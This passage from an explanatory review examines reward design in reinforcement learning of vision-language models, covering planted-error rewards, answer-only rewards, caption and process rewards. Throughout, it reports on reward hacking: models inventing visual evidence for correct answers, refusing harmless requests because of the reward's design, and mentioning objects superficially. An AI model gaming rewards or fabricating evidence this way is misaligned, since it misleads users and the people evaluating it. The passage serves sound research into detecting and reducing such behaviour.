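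One of the paper's examples, a photograph of three pedestrians, shows how errors can survive this process. The original model's caption describes them walking from left to right and the first-round caption from right to left, so one of the two must be wrong. The second-round caption mentions the three pedestrians and then a single one "further to the right", which reads like a fourth. Lu and colleagues report no new errors in either round.

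### Planting the error

In *ViCrit* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues avoid the need for a judge by creating the errors themselves:

1. They take a detailed caption written by a person, about 196 words long on average.
2. GPT-4 replaces one phrase with a plausible false one, such as "blue mug" with "green mug".
3. The model in training receives the image and the altered caption, and has to quote the false phrase.
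4. A program compares the answer with the planted phrase. A match earns 0.9, and the correct answer format earns another 0.1.

The models trained on this task also hallucinated less in their own captions. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 28.0% to 25.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 26.4% to 21.0% for the 72B version. Their average scores on eight general benchmarks rose by 2.4 and 3.4 points, respectively.

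The reward is imperfect because some of the human captions contain mistakes of their own, and a model that quotes one of these instead of the planted phrase gets no credit. The program also accepts extra words copied from around the planted phrase. Taken literally, this rule would reward a model for copying the whole caption, although Wang and colleagues do not report that any model did so.

The models also learned unevenly. On a test with 607 planted errors, the 7B model's overall accuracy rose from 21.9% to 35.6%, but its accuracy on errors about text in the image fell from 45.6% to 21.5%. The 72B model's accuracy on text errors fell from 54.4% to 25.3%. Both models also got worse at finding errors about position. Wang and colleagues blame an unbalanced mix of planted errors in the training data. If GPT-4 rarely altered text or positions, a model could get more reward by flagging colours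 and materials instead.

### What each reward can check

Consider a captioner that mistakes a coat on a chair for a dog and fails to mention a clock on the wall.

| Reward | The false dog lowers the reward if… | The missing clock lowers the reward if… |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score from a judge | the judge recognises the coat | the judge notices the clock and considers it important |
| Questions answered from the caption | it leads to a wrong answer | a question asks about it |
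| Differences from a reference | the judge lists the dog and recognises the coat | the reference mentions the clock |
| Planted errors | never, because the model writes no caption | never |

Listing differences can also miss errors that the caption and the reference share. If both mention a dog that is not in the image, the judge has no difference to check. Such errors should be rarer with references from people or an unrelated model than with those used in ClaimDiff-RL or VCap.

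Researchers can also use planted errors to test a judge before it gives any rewards. On Wang and colleagues' test, OpenAI's o3 quoted the planted phrase in 47.7% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 45.2%. For errors about position, the figures were only 22.2% and 21.0%. Newer models may do better, and exact matching is strict. But these were among the strongest models of mid-2025, and they were told that each caption contained an error.

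## Reasoning models rewarded for the final answer

Many questions about images, unlike requests for captions, have a single correct answer, such as a number on a chart or an angle in a diagram. Developers can therefore train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, with a program that compares only the final answer with the correct one. The program never receives the image, so it cannot misread it, but it also does not check the working. A model can therefore earn the full reward for a correct answer based on things the image does not show.

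### A right answer for a false reason

Suppose a bar chart shows that an ice-cream shop sold 50 tubs in June, 65 in July and 60 in August, and a model is asked which month had the highest sales. In one attempt, it reads the bars correctly and answers July. In another, it also answers July, but gives July's sales as 90 tubs and August's as 30. In a third, it reads June and July correctly, but gives August's sales as 70 and answers August.

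Both attempts that answer July get a reward of 1, and the one that answers August gets 0. If half of a group's attempts are correct, GRPO gives every token in the correct attempts an advantage of +1 and every token in the wrong ones −1. The update makes the invented 90 more probable, and it also makes the correct reading of July's bar less probable where it appears in the failed attempt.

Over many questions, careful reading should still earn more reward if it leads to more correct answers. But if reading the bars gives the right month 90% of the time and naming the usual peak month gives it 80% of the time, reading earns only 0.10 more on average. If every chart in the training data peaked in July, always answering July would earn more than reading. An answer-only reward encourages a model to use the image only as far as that improves its answers.

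In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with a similar case, where a trained model answers a chart question correctly but invents the visual evidence. They call this evidence hacking.

A model's working can also become less consistent with its answers during training. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, describe a response that derived X = −11 but then gave the correct final answer, 10. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with an answer-only reward, and its average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 49.0% to 53.6%. When they counted only correct answers that the working supported, accuracy rose only from 47.3% to 47.4%. The share of all responses whose working contradicted or failed to support the answer rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140.

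This measure misses the invented bar in the ice-cream example. A bar of 90 would make July the highest month, so the working supports the answer even though it misdescribes the chart.

### Three rewards for answering or refusing

Most of Yao and colleagues' experiments use a safety task rather than charts. The model receives an image and a request, and should answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. The researchers first tuned Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters on sample responses, then trained them with GRPO.

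Their "outcome-only" reward depends on whether the model refused, not on what it said:

| Request | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3 | −3 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Unclear | +2 | +0.5 |

If a model assigns probability p to a request being risky and 1 − p to it being harmless, refusing earns 3p − 1.5(1 − p) on average and answering earns the negative of that. Refusing is therefore better whenever p exceeds one third. The reward deducts nothing for false statements, but it does deduct 0.01 points per word, which lowers the threshold to about 23% when the answer would be 100 words and the refusal ten.

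The "answer-aware" reward gives less weight to the decision and adds up to 3 points for sharing words with a reference response. An output that contains a share c of the reference's words earns 3√c points, so a quarter of the words earns 1.5. A refusal shares few words with a helpful answer, which greatly weakens the incentive to refuse harmless requests. But word order doesn't affect these points, so "the mug is left of the kettle" and "the kettle is left of the mug" earn the same number.

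The "evidence-aware" reward also uses a list of things visible in the image, about 19 items on average, which a larger Qwen model prepared in advance. Mentioning items on the list adds up to 0.75 points. Using words that appear in neither the list nor the reference subtracts up to 1.6 points, depending on their share of the output.

### What counts as hacking

To evaluate the trained models, Yao and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-235B as an "oracle", a stronger model whose verdict stands in for the truth. It received the image, the request, the risk label and the reference response. They defined two rates:

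reward hacking rate = outputs that the oracle labels as hacking / all outputs

newly rewarded failure rate = the same share, but only among outputs that earn more reward than the model's output for the same request before reinforcement learning

Suppose the oracle labels 30 of 100 outputs as hacking, and 40 of the 100 earn more reward than before, including 20 of the hacking ones. The reward hacking rate is 30% and the newly rewarded failure rate is 50% (20 of 40), so the increases in reward are concentrated on bad outputs. Yao and colleagues found this pattern in the 2B and 32B models with both the outcome-only and the answer-aware reward. They conclude that training creates failures. The newly rewarded failure rate alone can't prove this, because the earlier outputs may also have been failures.

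The oracle's instructions define hacking mostly as needless refusal, stock phrases and generic answers. The rates below, which come from about 320 clearly harmless or clearly risky requests, are therefore a poor measure of how often the models invented visual evidence.

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Answer-aware | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
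| Evidence-aware, checked by keyword | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less under every reward, but they did not always improve. The oracle also scored, from 0 to 10, outputs from before and after reinforcement learning. With the outcome-only reward, 54.9% of the 32B model's outputs scored lower than before, and the average fell by 0.64 points. Since the hacking rate was 18.3%, most of the outputs that got worse were not labelled as hacking. They may have become shorter and less informative, because this reward deducts points for words and gives none for content. With the answer-aware reward, the 32B model's average rose by 0.22 points, although 26.4% of its outputs still got worse.

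Adding unclear requests to training and testing raised the rates further. With the outcome-only reward, the 2B model's rate reached 48.1%. That reward gives a higher score for refusing unclear requests whatever the image shows, so the result reflects the reward's design as much as the difficulty of the requests.

The training algorithm also mattered. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and took a point away for most other outputs. Models trained with GRPO had hacking rates of 48–53%, compared with 67–68% for models trained with RLOO. The GRPO models were also slower to learn how to earn the reward, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

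### Why keywords made things worse

Adding evidence checked by keyword raised the hacking rate by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points compared with the answer-aware reward. Each increase amounts to only about 7 to 11 outputs, but the rate rose at all four sizes.

The keyword check rewards a model for mentioning an object, even if what it says about the object is wrong. If the list contains "knife" and "table", a model can earn the bonus by naming both, whether or not it understands how they relate to the request. The penalty also applies to true details that are missing from both the list and the reference. Yao and colleagues believe the models learned to mention objects superficially. This is plausible, but the hacking rates can't confirm it because the hacking label covers both superficial mentions and needless refusals.

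On chart questions, they replaced the keyword check with a VLM judge. Given the image and the response, Qwen3-VL-235B classified the main claims as grounded, partly grounded or not grounded. The response gained 1 point if the claims were grounded, gained 0.25 if they were partly grounded and lost 1 if they were not grounded. The hacking rate was 8.5%, down from 10.0% with the answer-aware reward.

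Yao and colleagues conclude that evidence rewards help only if the check is reliable. Their comparison supports this less than it seems to, because they tested the keyword check on safety requests and the VLM judge on charts, so the difference could come from the tasks. They also used the same Qwen model to give the chart rewards and later count the failures, a weakness that ClaimDiff-RL shares. A fairer test would use both checks on the same questions and have people or an unrelated model evaluate the results.

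### Training without the picture

If rewarding only the final answer can reinforce invented evidence, a model might improve even when all its evidence is invented. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* by training Qwen2.5-VL on four versions of 2,100 geometry problems: the originals, one with blank images, one with random images from other problems, and one with the conditions and question removed from the text. The reward still depended on the original answer.

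The table shows average accuracy on four mathematical benchmarks, with the correct images and text restored.

| Training data | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.72% | 50.89% |
| Original problems | 44.74% | 53.52% |
| Blank images | 42.25% | 53.15% |
| Random images | 42.45% | 54.23% |
| Text removed | 42.34% | 53.51% |

The 3B model got about half of the usual gain from each kind of damaged data, while the 7B model got at least 86% of the usual gain. The 7B model did best when trained with random images, but its 0.7-point lead over training with the right images is too small to show that wrong images are better. Blank images also produced gains with two other training sets, including CLEVR, a set of questions about simple rendered objects.

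Without the diagram, the 7B model initially solved 9.7% of the geometry problems and the 3B model 7.6%. Some of these correct attempts combined an invented diagram with sound mathematics, so rewarding them could strengthen the models' mathematics. Most attempts with invented details were wrong and received no reward. After training on blank images, the two models solved 14.1% and 10.4% of such problems. Much of the gain probably came from abilities the models already had, as with the text models that improved when trained on random rewards.

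Zhang, Peng and colleagues also removed the images from the benchmarks. The accuracy of the normally trained 7B model fell from 53.52% to 30.68%, so it did use the images. Other results suggest that training mainly improved its textual reasoning. On MathVerse, a benchmark that varies how much information the text contains, normal training raised accuracy by 5.0 points when the text contained the most information and by 1.7 points when the image contained most of it.

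A small part of the benefit may still have come from learning to use the diagrams. Before training, the 3B model's accuracy was 15.9 points higher with images than without them. This gap grew to 18.6 points after normal training, but only to 16.8 after training on blank images.

### Does this training teach a model to see?

*Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) later explained when it does. The paper first confirmed the main result on the same geometry collection. Training on plain grey images gave a 3B model 52% of the gain from real images and a 7B model 78%. The 3B model's share was almost the same on questions where it already gave a readable answer before training, so its gain didn't come only from learning to format answers.

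They then tested separate visual skills. After ordinary training, the 3B model became better at reading a value at a marked place on a plot, but training on grey images helped almost as much. The model barely improved at locating a named point. When they trained for longer and also updated the vision encoder, accuracy on the geometry test rose from 17.5% to about 44%. Success at locating and reading named points fell from 45.5% to about 41%, which a developer tracking only the geometry score would have missed.

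Ye and colleagues generated plots of labelled points with questions meant to require looking at the image, such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" They paired each plot with another that had the same question. In one pair, the lowest point was at (−1, −1) in the first plot and (6, −1) in the second, so the answer changed from −1 to 6. Without the image, the untrained 7B model answered only 0.3% of the training questions correctly.

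The reward still checked only the answer and its format, but the model now learned to find the right point. On plots with 20 points, more than in any training plot, its accuracy rose from 42.5% to 87.5% after 100 steps. Training on grey images produced almost none of this improvement. When the researchers kept the images but added a caption from which the model could read the answer, the gain after 30 steps fell from 32.3 to 12.0 percentage points.

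Rewarding only the final answer can therefore teach a model to use images if the questions can't be answered without them. The plots are much simpler than photographs, and training on them alone lowered accuracy on ordinary visual questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. Training on a mixture that was one third plots avoided this loss and kept more than 80% of the gain in finding points.

Training in these experiments improved the models' use of visual information but not the information itself. Ye and colleagues kept the vision encoder fixed for the plot training, so each image produced the same visual tokens before and after. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) found something similar in agents trained in four environments. After training, simple classifiers could extract about as much information from the vision encoder as before, but more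 from the layers of the language model. The language model also attended more to visual tokens.

A model can pay more attention to an image and still misread it. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports increased attention to visual tokens across many training recipes, without consistent improvement in visual ability. *Perception-R1* (2025) reports that misperception caused 36 of the 50 errors examined from a model trained with an answer-only reward. It also found no significant improvement in perception over the original model, but the comparison covered only 50 problems, and one of the two models tested differed from its original on just six, so the test could easily have missed a real improvement.

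Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, note that training on text alone can match or beat training with images on benchmarks of questions about medical images. They propose testing models with the real image, a blank image and an image from another case, and measuring hallucinated visual reasoning separately from accuracy.

### Rewarding the description

Developers can also keep ordinary questions and reward part of the work that leads to the answer. In *Ground What You See*, Pan, Gan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-VL-7B plan where to look, write a caption, reason and then answer. A separate text-only model received the question and the caption. If that model answered correctly, Qwen got an additional reward.

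They also trained only on questions with the most varied rewards across 64 attempts and added a term to limit interference between training examples. The table compares the full method with ordinary GRPO. VideoHallucer tests hallucination about videos, POPE tests it with yes-or-no questions about photographs, and MathVista tests mathematical reasoning. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Training | VideoHallucer | POPE | MathVista |
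|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5 | 84.4 | 63.7 |
| GRPO | 42.3 | 83.6 | 69.3 |
| Full method without the caption reward | 48.6 | 86.6 | – |
| Full method | 50.8 | 88.7 | 69.4 |

Ordinary GRPO improved mathematical reasoning but increased hallucination, especially on video. The full method kept the mathematical gain and reduced hallucination below its original level. The caption reward accounts for about 2 points of the improvement on each hallucination test, and the other changes together account for the rest.

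In the ice-cream example, a caption that puts July's bar at 90 would still lead the text-only model to answer July. A question about the exact difference between July and August would expose the error. Vision-SR1's similar reward also misses errors that don't change the answer.

### Comparing correct attempts

Jia and colleagues kept the answer check and added a reward for better reasoning among the correct attempts. A language model ranks these attempts and scores each by the share of the others that it beats, with ties counting half. The program then subtracts the average score from each score and adds the result to the reward of 1 for a correct answer. Wrong attempts still get 0. If one of four correct attempts ranks first, two tie and one comes last, their total rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5.

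The share of answers that were both correct and supported by the working rose to 54.7%, from 47.4% with the answer-only reward. Ordinary accuracy also rose, from 53.6% to 55.9%. But the judge, gpt-oss-20b, does not receive the image. It can penalise a response that derives −11 but answers 10, but it cannot check a bar's height, so a policy could learn to make its invented details more coherent.

### Penalising a false claim where it occurs

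*Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (Min, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Perceval, a process reward model, meaning it grades steps in the reasoning and not only the final answer. Perceval receives the image, checks each claim about the image against it, and quotes the false ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced Perceval's training examples by marking errors in a Qwen model's responses.

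A program finds the quoted words in the response and lowers their advantage:

A′ = A − α × |A| for words in a false claim, and A′ = A for all others.

With α set to 0.1, a false claim gets an advantage of +0.9 in an attempt whose advantage is +1, and −1.1 in an attempt whose advantage is −1. So if a response gives the right month but invents the bar's height, the update still reinforces the invented height, though 10% less than the rest of the response. Like claim-by-claim rewards for captions, this method distinguishes true statements from false ones, but the final answer still determines whether the update reinforces or suppresses them.

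A stronger penalty lowered the 3B model's score on V-Star, a test of finding small objects in large photographs. The model scored 80.1% with ordinary GRPO, 83.3% with α at 0.1 and 78.5% with α at 0.3. Min and colleagues suggest that the stronger penalty penalized harmless words within the quoted passages too heavily.

The 7B model improved from 84.3% to 86.4% on the same test. The test has only 191 questions, so the gains amount to six more correct answers for the 3B model and four for the 7B model. Scores on most other benchmarks also improved, although the 7B model's score on chart questions fell from 85.2% to 84.4%.

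Ordinary GRPO had already raised the two models' V-Star scores by about 20 points, from 60.7% and 62.3%. Much of the training data consisted of similar searches for small objects, where a model can only guess if it doesn't use the image. Some of the improvement may come from learning how to answer such questions, but the improvement is consistent with Ye and colleagues' finding that rewarding only the final answer works better when the task requires the image.

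Perceval can also correct answers without further training. When it finds a false claim, a program cuts the response just before that claim and has the policy continue from there. With up to 16 tries, the 3B model reached 89.5% on V-Star, compared with 85.9% for a majority vote among 16 answers.

To check for reward hacking, Min and colleagues tracked the share of responses in which Perceval found a false claim during training. The share fell and then levelled off. They argue that it would have kept falling if the policy had been learning to deceive Perceval. But the share reflects only the errors that Perceval finds, so it could also level off while the policy makes more errors of a kind that Perceval misses. People could test this by checking claims that Perceval accepted early and late in training.
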